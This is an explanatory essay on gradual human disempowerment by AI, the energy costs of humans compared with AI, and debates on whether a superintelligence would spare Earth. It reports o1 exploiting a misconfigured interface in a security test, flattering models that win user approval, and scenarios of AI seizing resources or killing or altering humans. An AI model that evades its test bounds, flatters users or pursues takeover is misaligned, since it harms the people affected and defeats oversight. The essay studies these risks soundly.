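Trammell and Patel agree that democracy might not survive by default, but they argue that people who aren't needed for production could still cause destruction. These people's ability to disrupt the economy could give them enough power to demand a say in the laws. This seems a fragile basis for democracy, because Duvenaud expects governments to crack down on disruption, and a government with a robotic army could do so without asking soldiers to fire on a crowd. Trammell and Patel want to spread power by redistributing capital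 while people still have the votes to do it.

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine compare AI with the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have poorer citizens than countries with more diverse economies. They argue that once powerful people and institutions got their income from AI, they would lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people. Today's distribution of power could then become permanent, because people without capital would have no way to rise.

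Resource-rich countries support part of this argument. The Democratic Republic of Congo has resources worth trillions of dollars, yet an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But the country also had two devastating wars around the turn of the century, so its poverty is weak evidence of how states treat people whose work they hardly need. Qatar is a better test. Foreigners make up most of its population and do most of the work, yet the government provides citizens with free health care and well-paid public jobs. Citizens have little power over the emir, however, so Qatar suggests that a rich state may support people it does not need without giving them control.

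Some countries have grown rich from natural resources and remained democracies. Norway had been a parliamentary democracy for decades before it found oil in 1969, and it puts much of the revenue into a public fund. Botswana found diamonds soon after independence in 1966 and has held regular multi-party elections since. Its ruling party lost the 2024 election and left office. Revenue that does not depend on citizens' work is therefore not enough to destroy a democracy, at least where good institutions come first.

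These democracies are only a partial test, because neither Norway nor Botswana stopped needing its people. Norwegians still do the work outside the oil industry, pay taxes on it and serve in the army. AI could replace taxpayers, officials and soldiers at the same time. The examples do suggest that rules about ownership and voting are more likely to last if a country adopts them before the new wealth arrives.

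### Resistance and reversal

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that gradual scenarios leave out the people who would fight back. He criticizes Kulveit and colleagues' paper and a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. Both rely on feedback that makes matters worse. For example, when firms replace workers, those workers lose influence over the government, which then does less to protect the remaining jobs. Jedlička points out that feedback can also work against a trend. Layoffs might anger voters, who then elect a government that restricts layoffs.

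People respond to what they believe is happening, and their response can change what happens. If customers think a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Jedlička infers that the political effect of AI layoffs will depend on whom the public blames, even if bad management was the real cause. If many people believe a prediction that humans will be disempowered, their response could help prevent it.

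Beliefs have more effect when people organise around them. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines from 1830. Jedlička expects AI to divide people in a similar way. Workers and suppliers who depend on AI companies might join the owners as "AI-loyalists", while people who lose their jobs or autonomy become "anti-AI radicals". Many of those who lose their jobs would be skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were. Screenwriters went on strike in 2023 for rules on the use of AI.

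Early decisions can also shape a technology for a long time. Britain settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks with an Act of Parliament in 1846. The United States had more than 20 track widths before the Civil War, and the Union's victory sped up the adoption of one standard. One similar decision about AI is whether companies publish their models or control access to them. Such decisions could make protections for humans hard to undo, but also dependence on AI.

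Jedlička also expects different political systems to diverge. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger social insurance than the US, while the Chinese Communist Party controls both companies and public debate. A loss of human influence in one region would therefore not necessarily spread everywhere. This protection is weaker if Trammell and Patel are right about mobile capital, because a region that accepted slower growth to keep humans in control could end up small and vulnerable.

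His last group of mechanisms is psychological. People may become attached to AI companions and defend them. Jedlička cites a controlled study in which children formed strong bonds with non-verbal robots within days and turned to them for comfort when separated from their mothers. But people also tend to resist when they feel someone is taking away a freedom they value (psychologists call this reactance), so the same technology could create both supporters and opponents.

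Together, these mechanisms could produce what Jedlička calls a "social singularity". A technological singularity is a supposed threshold at which AI progress transforms the world, for instance when AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly. A social singularity is an upheaval that people cause because they expect that threshold, and it could come first. The upheaval must be powerful enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so protests or regulations that merely delay AI would not qualify. A social singularity might even prevent the technological one.

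Jedlička shows that a smooth decline is unlikely, but not that resistance would succeed. He acknowledges that the effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, that a government may emerge stronger from suppressing an uprising, and that his framework is not a predictive model. Duvenaud also expects conflict, but expects it to end in repression, so the two disagree mainly about who would win.

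Whether people keep control may depend on when they resist. As Restrepo's model shows, workers who wait until they are superfluous can no longer use a strike as leverage. They may still have votes, but those protect them only while governments hold fair elections and obey the results.

There was some counter-pressure in 2026, though nothing as large as a social singularity. In July, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed an open letter. They warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time, and called for institutions that steer AI towards complementing humans. Brynjolfsson and Korinek were among the organisers (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). The signatories of the four-sentence letter include some executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (Hürriyet Daily News, *Economists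 warn of AI's impacts on economy, jobs*).

The letter shows that many experts are already worried about the transformation they expect, which fits Jedlička's account. But it isn't binding, and some economists doubt that its main aim can be sustained. Trammell and Patel call it "hopeless" to try to steer technology so that human labour remains a bottleneck permanently. Developing technology that complements humans for another decade or two might still be worthwhile if people used the time to spread ownership and strengthen democratic control.

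California went further in September 2026, when it banned employers from leaving firing decisions to AI alone. The law is a much better example of negative feedback than a letter because it binds competing employers alike, but it covers only one kind of decision in one state. Managers could also approve whatever an AI system recommends.

### People who hand their judgment to AI

Shares and votes give people control only if people use them according to their own judgment. *Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and three co-authors, offers some evidence on how often people hand that judgment to a chatbot. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, using a tool that summarises conversations without exposing them to researchers. Two of the co-authors, Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

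One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model then rated the rest, from none to severe, on their potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's moral judgments with the AI's, or lead the user to delegate personal decisions and actions. For example, the AI might confirm a user's delusion, tell her whether she was a good person, or write her romantic messages for her word for word.

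Severe cases were rare. About 0.076% of conversations, or one in 1,300, had severe potential to distort beliefs. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000 a day. The rates for moral judgments and actions were lower, though both were above one in 10,000. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on society and culture or on health, and less than 1% of those on software development, which accounted for about 40% of use.

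These figures measure the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what a user values or does next. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user saying they regretted sending a message because "it wasn't me". They found signs of distorted beliefs in about 720 conversations (0.048% of the sample) and of distorted actions in about 270 (0.018%), but no signs of distorted moral judgments. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following advice may not return to say so.

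The model's ratings are rough. More than 95% were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but by that standard a moderate rating matches a severe one. The sample comes from one company's chatbot and mostly concerns private life, so it is weak evidence of how people would let AI guide their votes or investments. People can also ask for advice and stay in control, as patients do when they consult a doctor.

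In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. This is more worrying for Davidson's case than the overall rates, because a company that trained its models to win approval could end up selling flattering advisers, and Davidson relies on truthful ones to warn people that they are losing control. Such conversations also became more common in this set between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may reflect a change in which users gave feedback.

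Davidson considers this possibility himself, imagining companies that flatter their customers and stop offering truthful AI on subjects that make the companies look bad. He finds the story coherent but not very threatening, because AI must be truthful wherever users can check it, and that truthfulness might carry over to other subjects. But an investor may not be able to check a claim about who will control her wealth in 50 years, even though she can check last year's returns.

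## How much energy a human life uses, and how AI compares

If people lose both their wages and their political power, what happens to them may depend on how many resources it takes to support them. A human body runs on about as much power as an incandescent light bulb. But growing people's food on farmland, heating their homes and keeping the planet from freezing with sunlight each take far more energy than the body itself uses.

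Power is the rate at which something uses energy. One watt (W) is one joule (J) per second. A 100 W bulb left on continuously uses 100 watt-hours (Wh) in an hour and 876 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in a year. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts and a terawatt (TW) is a trillion.

### From one brain to the whole Earth

*More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of brain-inspired computing, gives the power use of the brain as about 20 W and of the whole body as about 100 W. A body therefore uses 2.4 kWh a day, or roughly 2,100 kilocalories, which is an ordinary diet. For 8 billion people, this comes to 800 GW. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the same figure.

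People use much more energy outside their bodies than inside them. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), the world's energy supply passed 600 exajoules (600 × 10¹⁸ J) in 2025, an average of 19 TW, or about 2,400 W per person. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source of new energy in 2025* notes that 86% of the supply came from fossil fuels, which lose roughly two-thirds of their energy during combustion. If no other energy were lost, each person would get about 1,000 W of useful energy.

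Food takes more energy still, if we count the sunlight that grows it. Farmland covers roughly 48 million square kilometres, about a third of the world's land, and most of it is pasture. Each person's share is 6,000 square metres, or an acre and a half. Sunlight delivers about 180 W per square metre, averaged over day and night, so a person's share of farmland receives about a million watts. This is 10,000 times what the body runs on. The ratio is so large because crops store only about 1% of the sunlight that reaches them, people eat only part of each plant, and livestock use up most of the energy in their feed.

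Earth as a whole intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, or 174,000 TW. (If Anyone Builds It gives this fraction correctly, but the percentage printed beside it is a hundred times too high.)

| What people use | Per person | 8 billion people | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 20 W | 160 GW | 4 parts in 10¹⁶ |
| Body | 100 W | 800 GW | 2 parts in 10¹⁵ |
| Today's energy supply | 2,400 W | 19 TW | 5 parts in 10¹⁴ |
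| Sunlight on farmland | 1.1 million W | 9,000 TW | 2 parts in 10¹¹ |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 22 million W | 174,000 TW | 4.5 parts in 10¹⁰ |

The energy needed to keep humans therefore varies about 200,000-fold, depending on whether it covers only food for 8 billion people or all the sunlight that reaches Earth. The lower estimate, 2 parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output, leaves out the energy used to produce the food. The higher one includes sunlight that falls on deserts and open ocean.

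Better technology could bring the energy needed to feed a person closer to what the body uses. If factories could turn electricity into food at 10% efficiency, a person would need 1,000 W of electricity instead of a million watts of sunlight. Solar panels that convert 20% of sunlight could supply this from about 28 square metres, the area of a large living room. Nobody feeds a population this way today, so humans still need farmland.

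Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, for ordinary computing as well as AI. That is an average of 55 GW, or 7 W per person, which is 7% of what human bodies use. The International Energy Agency expects data centres' use to grow by roughly 15% a year through 2030, according to Newser's *Altman: Training Humans Takes Resources, Too*. If growth continued at that rate, they would match the 800 GW that human bodies use after about 19 years.

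### Energy per word

A computer chip draws hundreds of watts and a brain only 20 W, but the chip processes far more text, so Olin-Ammentorp compares the energy each uses per word. People speak at about 200 words a minute, and a brain uses 1,200 J in that time, which gives 6 J per word. Olin-Ammentorp uses published measurements of 12 language models running on two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the B200. Language models read and write text in chunks called tokens, and Olin-Ammentorp assumes two tokens per word. The models used clearly less energy per word than people.

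*Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) cites a wider range of 0.36 to 7.2 J per token, depending on the size of the model, and adopts a middle value of 1.8 J. At two tokens per word, the range is 0.7 to 14 J per word and the middle value is 3.6 J. That is less than the brain's 6 J per spoken word, but the largest models may use more than the brain does. If we count the whole body, a person uses 30 J per spoken word, more than twice the top of the models' range.

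The machines' advantage depends on batching, which means handling many requests at once. To produce a token, a chip has to move the model's stored parameters out of memory, and this takes about the same energy whether it serves one user or fifty. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token as

E = m + k/b

where b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the energy for moving the parameters and m is the extra energy for each request. If m were 1 J and k were 50 J, a chip serving one user would spend 51 J on each token, while a chip serving 50 users would spend 2 J. Brains are efficient without batching because they store memories where they use them. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that a brain's connections hold 59 to 590 terabytes, at least 200 times as much as the largest of 170 AI chips. A data centre with thousands of customers can always fill a batch, but a robot working alone on a farm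 cannot, so physical work may favour people for longer than these figures suggest.

Word count is also a poor measure of work, because a model may write thousands of words of reasoning to reach a one-line answer, and a person may think for an hour before giving a one-word answer.

### Energy per finished task

*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring finished pieces of work. Zeinali and colleagues gave AI systems 220 tasks from 44 occupations, such as drawing up the accounts for a music tour, and compared each result with the work of a human expert. Another AI model judged the pairs without knowing which result was the expert's. If the AI system won or tied, it got credit for the time the expert had taken, minus its own. If it lost, it got no credit, but its energy still counted.

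GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, produced more value than any other system. It used about 119 Wh per task and saved an average of 1.64 hours of expert time. That is 73 Wh per hour saved, which is less than the 100 Wh a human body uses in an hour but more than three times what the brain uses. A smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, produced a little over half as much value but used only about 26 Wh per hour saved.

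| | Energy per hour of expert work |
|---|---|
| Human brain | 20 Wh |
| Gemma 4 31B | 26 Wh |
| GLM 5.2 | 73 Wh |
| Human body | 100 Wh |
| GLM 5.2, compared with experts who used AI | 210 Wh |
| GLM 5.2, with four attempts at each task | 240 Wh |

Whether a person or an AI uses less energy depends on the test. Experts who used AI worked faster and produced better results, so GLM 5.2 matched them less often and saved less time when it did. Running it four times on each task and counting the best result produced more successes, but not enough to make up for the extra energy. The kind of work also matters, since GLM 5.2 needed about 35 Wh for each hour it saved in engineering and about 185 Wh in law. The legal figure is based on only five tasks.

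These figures leave out cooling and other overheads in the data centre, the energy used to train the models, and the time somebody would spend checking the results. The AI judge is also fallible, and agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 sampled comparisons.

Energy use would have little effect on whether an employer chose GLM 5.2 or the human expert. Zeinali and colleagues estimate that running GLM 5.2 costs $1.92 per task and that its successful work is worth $74 at experts' wages. At 7 cents per kWh, a typical American industrial price, the 119 Wh it uses per task would cost less than one cent. Almost all of the $1.92 pays for hardware, so GLM 5.2 would still be far cheaper than the expert if it used ten times as much electricity.

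### How much more efficient machines could become

Litowitz and colleagues compare the energy current AI models use per token with a physical minimum. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J. Litowitz and colleagues treat a token as 12 bits, so the minimum is 3.4 × 10⁻²⁰ J per token. Current models use about 5 × 10¹⁹ times as much.

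This ratio greatly overstates the room for improvement, because a model performs around 10¹² calculations to produce one token and today's chips erase bits in each of them. If every calculation erased only one bit, current models would still use about 600 million times the minimum energy. No known physical law would stop machines from using much less energy per word than a brain.

More efficient machines may still use more energy in total. Litowitz and colleagues cite the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that James Watt's efficient steam engine had increased England's coal consumption, because cheaper power was worth using in more industries. They see the same pattern in AI, where each fall in the price of a token makes new uses worthwhile. Under a high projection, AI in the United States would use 326 TWh in 2028. That is less than 5 W for each person on Earth, which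 at current efficiency could produce 169,000 words per person a day, about ten times as many as a person speaks.

### The energy needed to "train a human"

At an event in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called concern about AI's electricity use fair but objected to the usual comparison with humans. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*. He cited 20 years of life, the food a person eats in that time, and the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. He thought it fairer to compare the energy a trained model and an educated person each need to answer a question, and said AI had "probably" caught up by that measure.

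A human body running at 100 W uses 17.5 megawatt-hours (MWh) in 20 years. Including the average person's share of the world's energy supply brings the total to about 420 MWh. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that 25 years of human life take about as much energy as training a language model with 10 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Training one of the largest models can take tens of gigawatt-hours. A 20 gigawatt-hour training run would use as much energy as the bodies of over 1,100 people use in their first 20 years. But a company can copy a trained model, whereas every human expert has to grow up separately. If 100 million people used the model, each one's share of the training energy would be 200 Wh, which a body uses in two hours.

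Altman's claim about answering questions is plausible for some questions. In June 2025 he put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 Wh, enough to run a brain for about a minute or a body for 12 seconds. So AI would use less energy than a brain on a question that takes a person more than about a minute, if the AI's answer is as good. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that Altman's figure predates OpenAI's newer models, and that making an image, for example, takes a different amount of energy from answering a question.

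Industry leaders and sustainability advocates criticized the remark, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026). Newser reports that people online called it dehumanizing. *Sam Altman Is Losing His Grip on Humanity* (2026), an essay on the site Kritik Bakış, treats the remark as a common position in the AI industry, because a week earlier Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had likened training models to human evolution and everyday learning.

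Evolution is the weakest part of Altman's comparison. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so ChatGPT also depends on the 100 billion people who lived before us. If the energy they used counts toward a modern human's total, it should count toward ChatGPT's too.

Children need food whether or not they ever answer a question, and parents don't feed them in order to produce experts, so the energy used in the first 20 years of life also shouldn't be attributed to answering questions. Altman used the comparison to defend AI's electricity use, and did not suggest spending less on children. But if someone used it to argue that people are an inefficient way to get answers, they would wrongly count that 17.5 MWh as energy AI could save.

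### Why replacing a worker does not save her upkeep

The bank's loan approver shows where that argument goes wrong. She works 1,800 hours a year, but her body uses energy in all 8,760 hours of the year, which comes to about 490 Wh for each hour she works. Spreading the energy of her first 20 years over a 40-year career adds another 240 Wh. On this accounting, an hour of her work takes 730 Wh, ten times the 73 Wh that GLM 5.2 needs to save an hour of expert time, so replacing her would seem to save 90% of the energy.

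Replacing her saves the bank money but increases total energy use. If she spends the hour reading at home, her body still uses 100 Wh, and the machine uses another 73 Wh.

Some work-related energy use does end. If she used to drive 40 kilometres a day in a petrol car, staying at home saves around 24 kWh a day, as much as her body uses in ten days. The bank may also be able to close her office. But she could have made most of these savings by working from home.

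Energy use per task affects whether people or machines do the work, but much less than price does. Whether people are too costly to keep depends instead on the opportunity cost of the energy and land they use. A machine that needed no energy could take every job without changing the cost of feeding the former workers.

Replacing human work would take little energy. Suppose 3.5 billion people each work 2,000 hours a year, and machines take over all of it, using 73 Wh for each hour of work. The machines would use about 510 TWh a year, slightly more than data centres used in 2025 and about 0.3% of the world's energy supply. Physical work would raise the total, since robots have to lift and move things. But even if machines used 100 times as much energy per hour, they would need less than a third of today's supply. Serious competition for energy would therefore arise only if machines did far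 more work than people ever did.

### AI that runs on 20 watts

In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman, an independent researcher, asks what would happen if AI could do the work of top professionals on the same 20 W as a human brain. At 7 cents per kWh, the electricity would cost about a seventh of a cent an hour, while many professionals in the United States earn more than $100 an hour.

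He then estimates how many such minds Earth could power. If machines captured 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth, they would have about a million watts per person. That is enough for 50,000 AI minds at 20 W each, or 10,000 robots at the human body's 100 W. An AI mind working every hour of the year at $100 an hour would do nearly $900,000 worth of work, so 50,000 of them would do roughly $50 billion worth a year per person at today's wages.

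Nobody would earn $50 billion, because the price of skilled work would fall if the supply grew 50,000-fold, but the figure is a useful measure of capacity. It also explains why Shulman isn't worried about people without wages. As in Restrepo's model, supporting them gets easier as output grows. Governments in some places already spend half of national output, though they would have to stay willing to spend some of it on their citizens.

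The human brain runs on 20 W, so that much power is physically enough for human-level thought. Engineers may not be able to build a machine that efficient, though, because brains differ greatly from chips, as the figures on memory show. GLM 5.2 ran on groups of eight H200 chips, each of which draws up to 700 W.

Finding enough space for solar panels is a more immediate difficulty. Panels that convert 20% of sunlight yield about 36 W per square metre on average, so capturing 5% of Earth's sunlight as electricity would take about 240 million square kilometres of them. That is nearly half the planet's surface and much more than its total land area. Panels twice as efficient would still need an area equal to 80% of that land. An economy on this scale would have to build across the oceans, take over farmland or find another source of energy.

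Duvenaud imagines that an acre could run millions of digital minds. If 20% efficient solar panels covered the whole acre, they would produce about 150 kW, enough for about 7,000 minds at the brain's 20 W each. A million minds could run on that power only if each used less than a hundredth as much as a brain. Otherwise the acre would need electricity from elsewhere, and it would be valuable mainly as a site, not for its sunlight.

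### When machines would reach Earth's limits

How soon this competition begins depends mainly on how fast machines' energy use grows. If it starts at S and grows by a fraction g each year, the time until it reaches a limit P is

years = ln(P/S) / ln(1 + g)

The table starts from the 55 GW that data centres used in 2025. The slowest rate is the 15% forecast for data centres, extended far beyond 2030. The fastest is a doubling every year, though Shulman thinks a fully automated economy might copy all its machinery every few months. The 30% rate is an illustrative middle case.

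| Level of machine energy use | Power | 15% a year | 30% a year | 100% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All human bodies | 800 GW | 19 years | 10 years | 4 years |
| Today's world energy supply | 19 TW | 42 years | 22 years | 8 years |
| 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs | 1,200 TW | 71 years | 38 years | 14 years |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 174,000 TW | 107 years | 57 years | 22 years |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ W | 261 years | 139 years | 53 years |

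These are not forecasts. World energy supply grew by 1.7% in 2025, and shortages of chips, copper or power stations could limit the growth of machines for decades. But the results depend little on the starting point. If AI used only a tenth of data centres' electricity, growth of 30% a year would reach each level about nine years later. A thousandfold improvement in efficiency would delay each level by only about 26 years if the amount of machine work kept growing at 30% a year.

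Heat would become a problem well before machines used as much energy as Earth gets from the Sun. Nearly all the energy machines use ends up as heat, which Earth has to radiate into space. The radiation increases with the fourth power of temperature, so 1% more heat raises the absolute temperature by about a quarter of 1%, or 0.7°C at the surface. Ten per cent more heat would warm the surface by about 7°C. These figures leave out feedbacks, such as extra water vapour, that would probably increase the warming. Today's energy use is far too small for this to matter. Litowitz and colleagues cite an estimate that solar cells supplying all the world's electricity would warm the planet by about 0.006°C through waste heat.

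Energy sources differ greatly in how much they heat Earth. Nuclear power, or power beamed down from space, adds heat that Earth would not otherwise have received. Solar panels add much less, because they mostly use sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway. A machine economy that ran on nuclear fusion would therefore reach the heat limit before it ran out of room, while one that ran on solar power would run out of room first. Machines can tolerate more heat than people and crops can, so people would suffer before machines did.

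Shulman thinks waste heat is the hardest limit on Earth to engineer around. He suggests governments could treat it like climate change and divide heat-emission quotas among countries, perhaps by population. If they did divide them by population, Singapore, which has about 8,000 people per square kilometre, would get as much per person as Canada, which has only a few people per square kilometre. People would own rights to the scarce resource even if they did none of the work, but the quotas would have value only if someone could enforce them against the machines' owners.

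The limit would also push machines to expand into space, where far more solar energy is available. While they were confined to Earth, leaving it to humans would hold them back considerably, because almost everything they could use is there. Once they had spread through the solar system, leaving Earth to humans would mean giving up only about one part in 2.2 billion of the available solar energy. An economy growing by 30% a year expands by that proportion in about a twentieth of a second.

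Even then, Earth would not automatically keep its sunlight. If Anyone Builds It describes a Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar collectors around the Sun that capture most of its light. Collectors between Earth and the Sun would leave the planet in the dark unless their operators kept a gap open for it. The gap would have to keep pace with Earth, even though collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster, and the operators would have to aim the collectors' own heat away from the planet. If Anyone Builds It considers this probably possible but says it would take effort, so sparing Earth would require somewhat more than the half-billionth of the Sun's light that falls on it.

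## Whether those in control would pay the cost of keeping humans

Earth receives only half a billionth of the Sun's light, so machines that had spread through the solar system could leave the planet to humans and lose very little. Whether AI systems had seized power or a machine-run economy decided who gets land and energy, killing everybody for such a small gain would seem strange. Most writers on the subject agree that the gain is small, but they disagree about whether the machines would have any reason to give it up.

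### The billionaire and the $77

Some people who want AI developed as fast as possible argue that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* responds by comparing sunlight to the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, which it puts at $170 billion. If you took the same fraction of that fortune as Earth receives of the Sun's light, you would get about $77. Arnault would not miss $77, but that doesn't mean he will give it to you. Yudkowsky's point is that what Arnault does with the $77 depends almost entirely on what he wants, and very little on how rich he is.

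Random generosity would not help either. If Arnault spent everything in random lots of $77, he could pay for about 2.2 billion things, but there are far more things he could spend $77 on. Yudkowsky also rules out trade, because the AI could probably get more from Earth's sunlight by using it directly than by trading it to humans.

He also explains why he doesn't expect AI systems to settle for a few gigawatts. If an AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another. Developers want systems that solve hard problems, and training on hard problems rewards persistence. In a 2024 security test, for example, OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control interface and used it to start the program and make it print the answer. This is good evidence that such training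 produces systems that find unexpected routes to a goal, but much weaker evidence that they would seek a whole star's energy, since o1's task was complete once it had the answer.

Yudkowsky means the analogy to refute only the inference that Earth is safe because the solar system is large. He adds that if AI cared about humans, the solar system would not need to be large, because 800 GW would keep everyone's body running. A commenter on the version posted to the discussion site LessWrong, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, accepted the conditional claim that if AIs don't care about people, they won't spare them.

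The Arnault analogy may understate how likely AI systems are to care about humans, because Arnault has no connection with the stranger who asks him for money. AI systems learn from human writing, and companies train them to help people. Most people would also expect Arnault to pay $77 to rescue a stranger drowning in front of him.

### What sparing Earth would cost

*If Anyone Builds It* adds that sparing humans would require an AI to give up more than sunlight. AI will start out on Earth, where it could boil the oceans to cool its computers and turn rock into space probes. Leaving the oceans and rock alone would slow its spread into space, and the delay would put more galaxies permanently out of reach because the universe is expanding.

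Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on LessWrong, estimates that about 4 billion galaxies are still within reach and that one is lost every few years. If one is lost every three years, a month's delay loses about one 144-billionth of the total. At 100 billion stars per galaxy, the Sun is one of 4 × 10²⁰ reachable stars, so losing it is equivalent to a delay of about a thousandth of a second. An AI that wanted as much of the universe as possible would therefore care mainly about how quickly it could leave Earth.

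Keeping humans would take a much larger share of the machines' resources while they are still confined to Earth. At Bangladesh's density of about 1,300 people per square kilometre, 8 billion people would occupy about 6 million square kilometres, or 4% of the world's land. The share falls to less than a billionth if the machines compare it with what they expect to have eventually rather than what they have now.

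Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, mentions fuel as another reason to destroy the biosphere. He recalls calculating years ago that burning everything alive on a square metre of ground yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight there. If that held for all land, the total would equal what the Sun emits in about 60 microseconds. This energy could give machines a useful boost in their first weeks but would add almost nothing later.

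A swarm of solar collectors would come later still. *Eternity in six hours* (Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, 2013) describes machines that dismantle Mercury in 31 years and surround the Sun with mirrors made from it. The mirrors power further mining, so the machines move most of the material in the last four years. Earth would get nearly normal sunlight for about 27 years and then lose almost all of it within a few more. The machines could therefore wait until late in the project to decide whether to spare Earth.

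The gap would have to be much larger than half a billionth of the swarm, because the Sun is over 100 times as wide as Earth and light from its whole disc converges on us. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a gap that kept the full disc visible would have to be about 860,000 kilometres across, which is one part in 73,000 of the swarm. Earth also moves, so the mirrors would have to keep steering out of the path of its sunlight. Alternatively, the builders could leave an empty ring all the way round, which would take up 0.7% of the swarm. Nearly all the light that passed through the gap would miss Earth, though, so a second layer of collectors further out could recover most of it.

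| What the machines give up | Share | Equivalent share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| A month's delay | 1 in 144 billion of the reachable galaxies | $1.20 |
| The sunlight that reaches Earth | 1 in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light | $77 |
| A gap that follows Earth, with no second layer | 1 in 73,000 of the Sun's light | $2.3 million |
| An empty ring, with no second layer | 0.7% of the Sun's light | $1.3 billion |
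| Land for 8 billion people at Bangladesh's density | 4% of Earth's land | $7 billion |

A swarm of solar collectors around the Sun could freeze the biosphere, as Soares expects, or overheat it, depending on where the energy goes and whether the swarm leaves a gap for sunlight to reach Earth. If the swarm used the energy near the Sun and gave off heat evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much energy as it does now, but as infrared, which plants cannot use. If the swarm also left a gap, Earth would receive nearly twice as much energy as it does now and overheat. If the swarm sent most of its energy elsewhere, Earth would freeze unless there were a gap.

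### Why very slight concern might be enough

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares that the argument needed numbers. He guesses that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, and that keeping Earth livable would delay it by closer to a month than a year. Because these amounts are so small, he argues, even a tiny preference about humans would determine whether the AI spared them.

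Let c be the fraction of its resources that an AI gives up by sparing humans, and let v be the value it places on their survival, as a fraction of the value it places on everything else it could do. The AI spares them if

v > c

If c is a billionth, an AI that cares about human survival two billionths as much as everything else will let people live. Equally, an AI that slightly prefers to get rid of them will do so.

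In the comments on another post by Soares, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), Christiano argues that v is probably above zero. His main evidence is that humans, the only intelligent species we have observed, spend well over a millionth of their resources on what weaker creatures want. A trillionth of humanity's resources would be only about $100 a year. He expects AI systems to have many untidy preferences, as people do, so they have many chances to end up with one that concerns humans. Training also rewards them for imitating kind people and for appearing kind.

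As Christiano describes it, Yudkowsky replies that human kindness depended on a long list of accidents, such as our need to trade favours and our habit of understanding others through empathy, and that AI systems will not share that history. Christiano thinks the long list counts against Yudkowsky, because if ten separate features each made humans a little kinder, kindness doesn't look like a fluke, and a different process could easily have ten such features of its own.

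Christiano finds one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped human kindness before humans became very clever, whereas developers keep training AI systems as the systems become clever, which could remove their kindness. He thinks this would happen only if kindness were a disadvantage in training. His own case rests on a single species, which is a very small sample.

Soares grants that a trillionth of an AI's resources could give people now alive an enjoyable future if used in precisely the right way, but he doubts that the AI would use them that way. If he had $5 to help fish, he would rather help them become wiser beings who understood friendship than give them what fish want. An AI that slightly liked humans might similarly prefer to alter them, or to use the same resources for something humanlike that it liked more. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone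 Builds It, Everyone Dies*, therefore calls caring about us in the right way "a narrow target".

Christiano answers that ordinary kindness includes paying attention to objections, so if people tried to help some creatures and the creatures hated it, most people would try something else. Another commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* finds human kindness less reassuring. He loathes factory farming and wishes chickens well, but would not mind a future without any chickens. However, Christiano's claim is about creatures that already exist, and not wanting more chickens is different from killing the ones alive now.

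The exchange made Soares somewhat more inclined to think that an AI with more or less random goals would keep humans and alter them instead of killing them, which may not be much better. Another commenter pointed out that an AI that picked up a trace of human kindness might also pick up some human cruelty, such as enjoying power over others. Christiano agreed that an AI's preferences about people might conflict with their own, and argues only that it is unlikely to have no such preferences.

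### When keeping people alive gets expensive

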